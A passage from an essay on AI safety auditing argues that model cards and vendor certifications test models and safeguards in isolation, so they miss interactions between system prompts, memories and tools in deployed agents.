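Anthropic's cards from 2026 do compare models with products. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through its programming interface without a system prompt. In the card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that the model without safeguards was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most tests of computer attack and defence, and that with safeguards it performed about as well as Opus 4.7.

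Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the models had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely addressed this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai and was still working on a fix in training. Another company that used the same model with its own prompt would not automatically get this improvement, so its auditor could not rely on results from claude.ai.

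These comparisons cover one addition at a time. To find an interaction between the system prompt and, say, a user's stored memories, a developer would have to test each prompt with and without the memories.

Bajaj and colleagues claim that present standards audit models in isolation. Anthropic's cards are at least a partial exception, but many companies that sell business agents do even less. Staufer and colleagues found that these companies define safety mainly through compliance and data security, with certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. A company could meet every requirement for protecting customer data without ever testing whether a new tool is safe to use with an agent's existing memory.

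Several of these platforms also leave the choice of tools and guardrails to customers. Calder and colleagues expected that telephone services from competing companies would first run together on the live network. Similarly, all the parts of a customised agent may first run together in the customer's own business.
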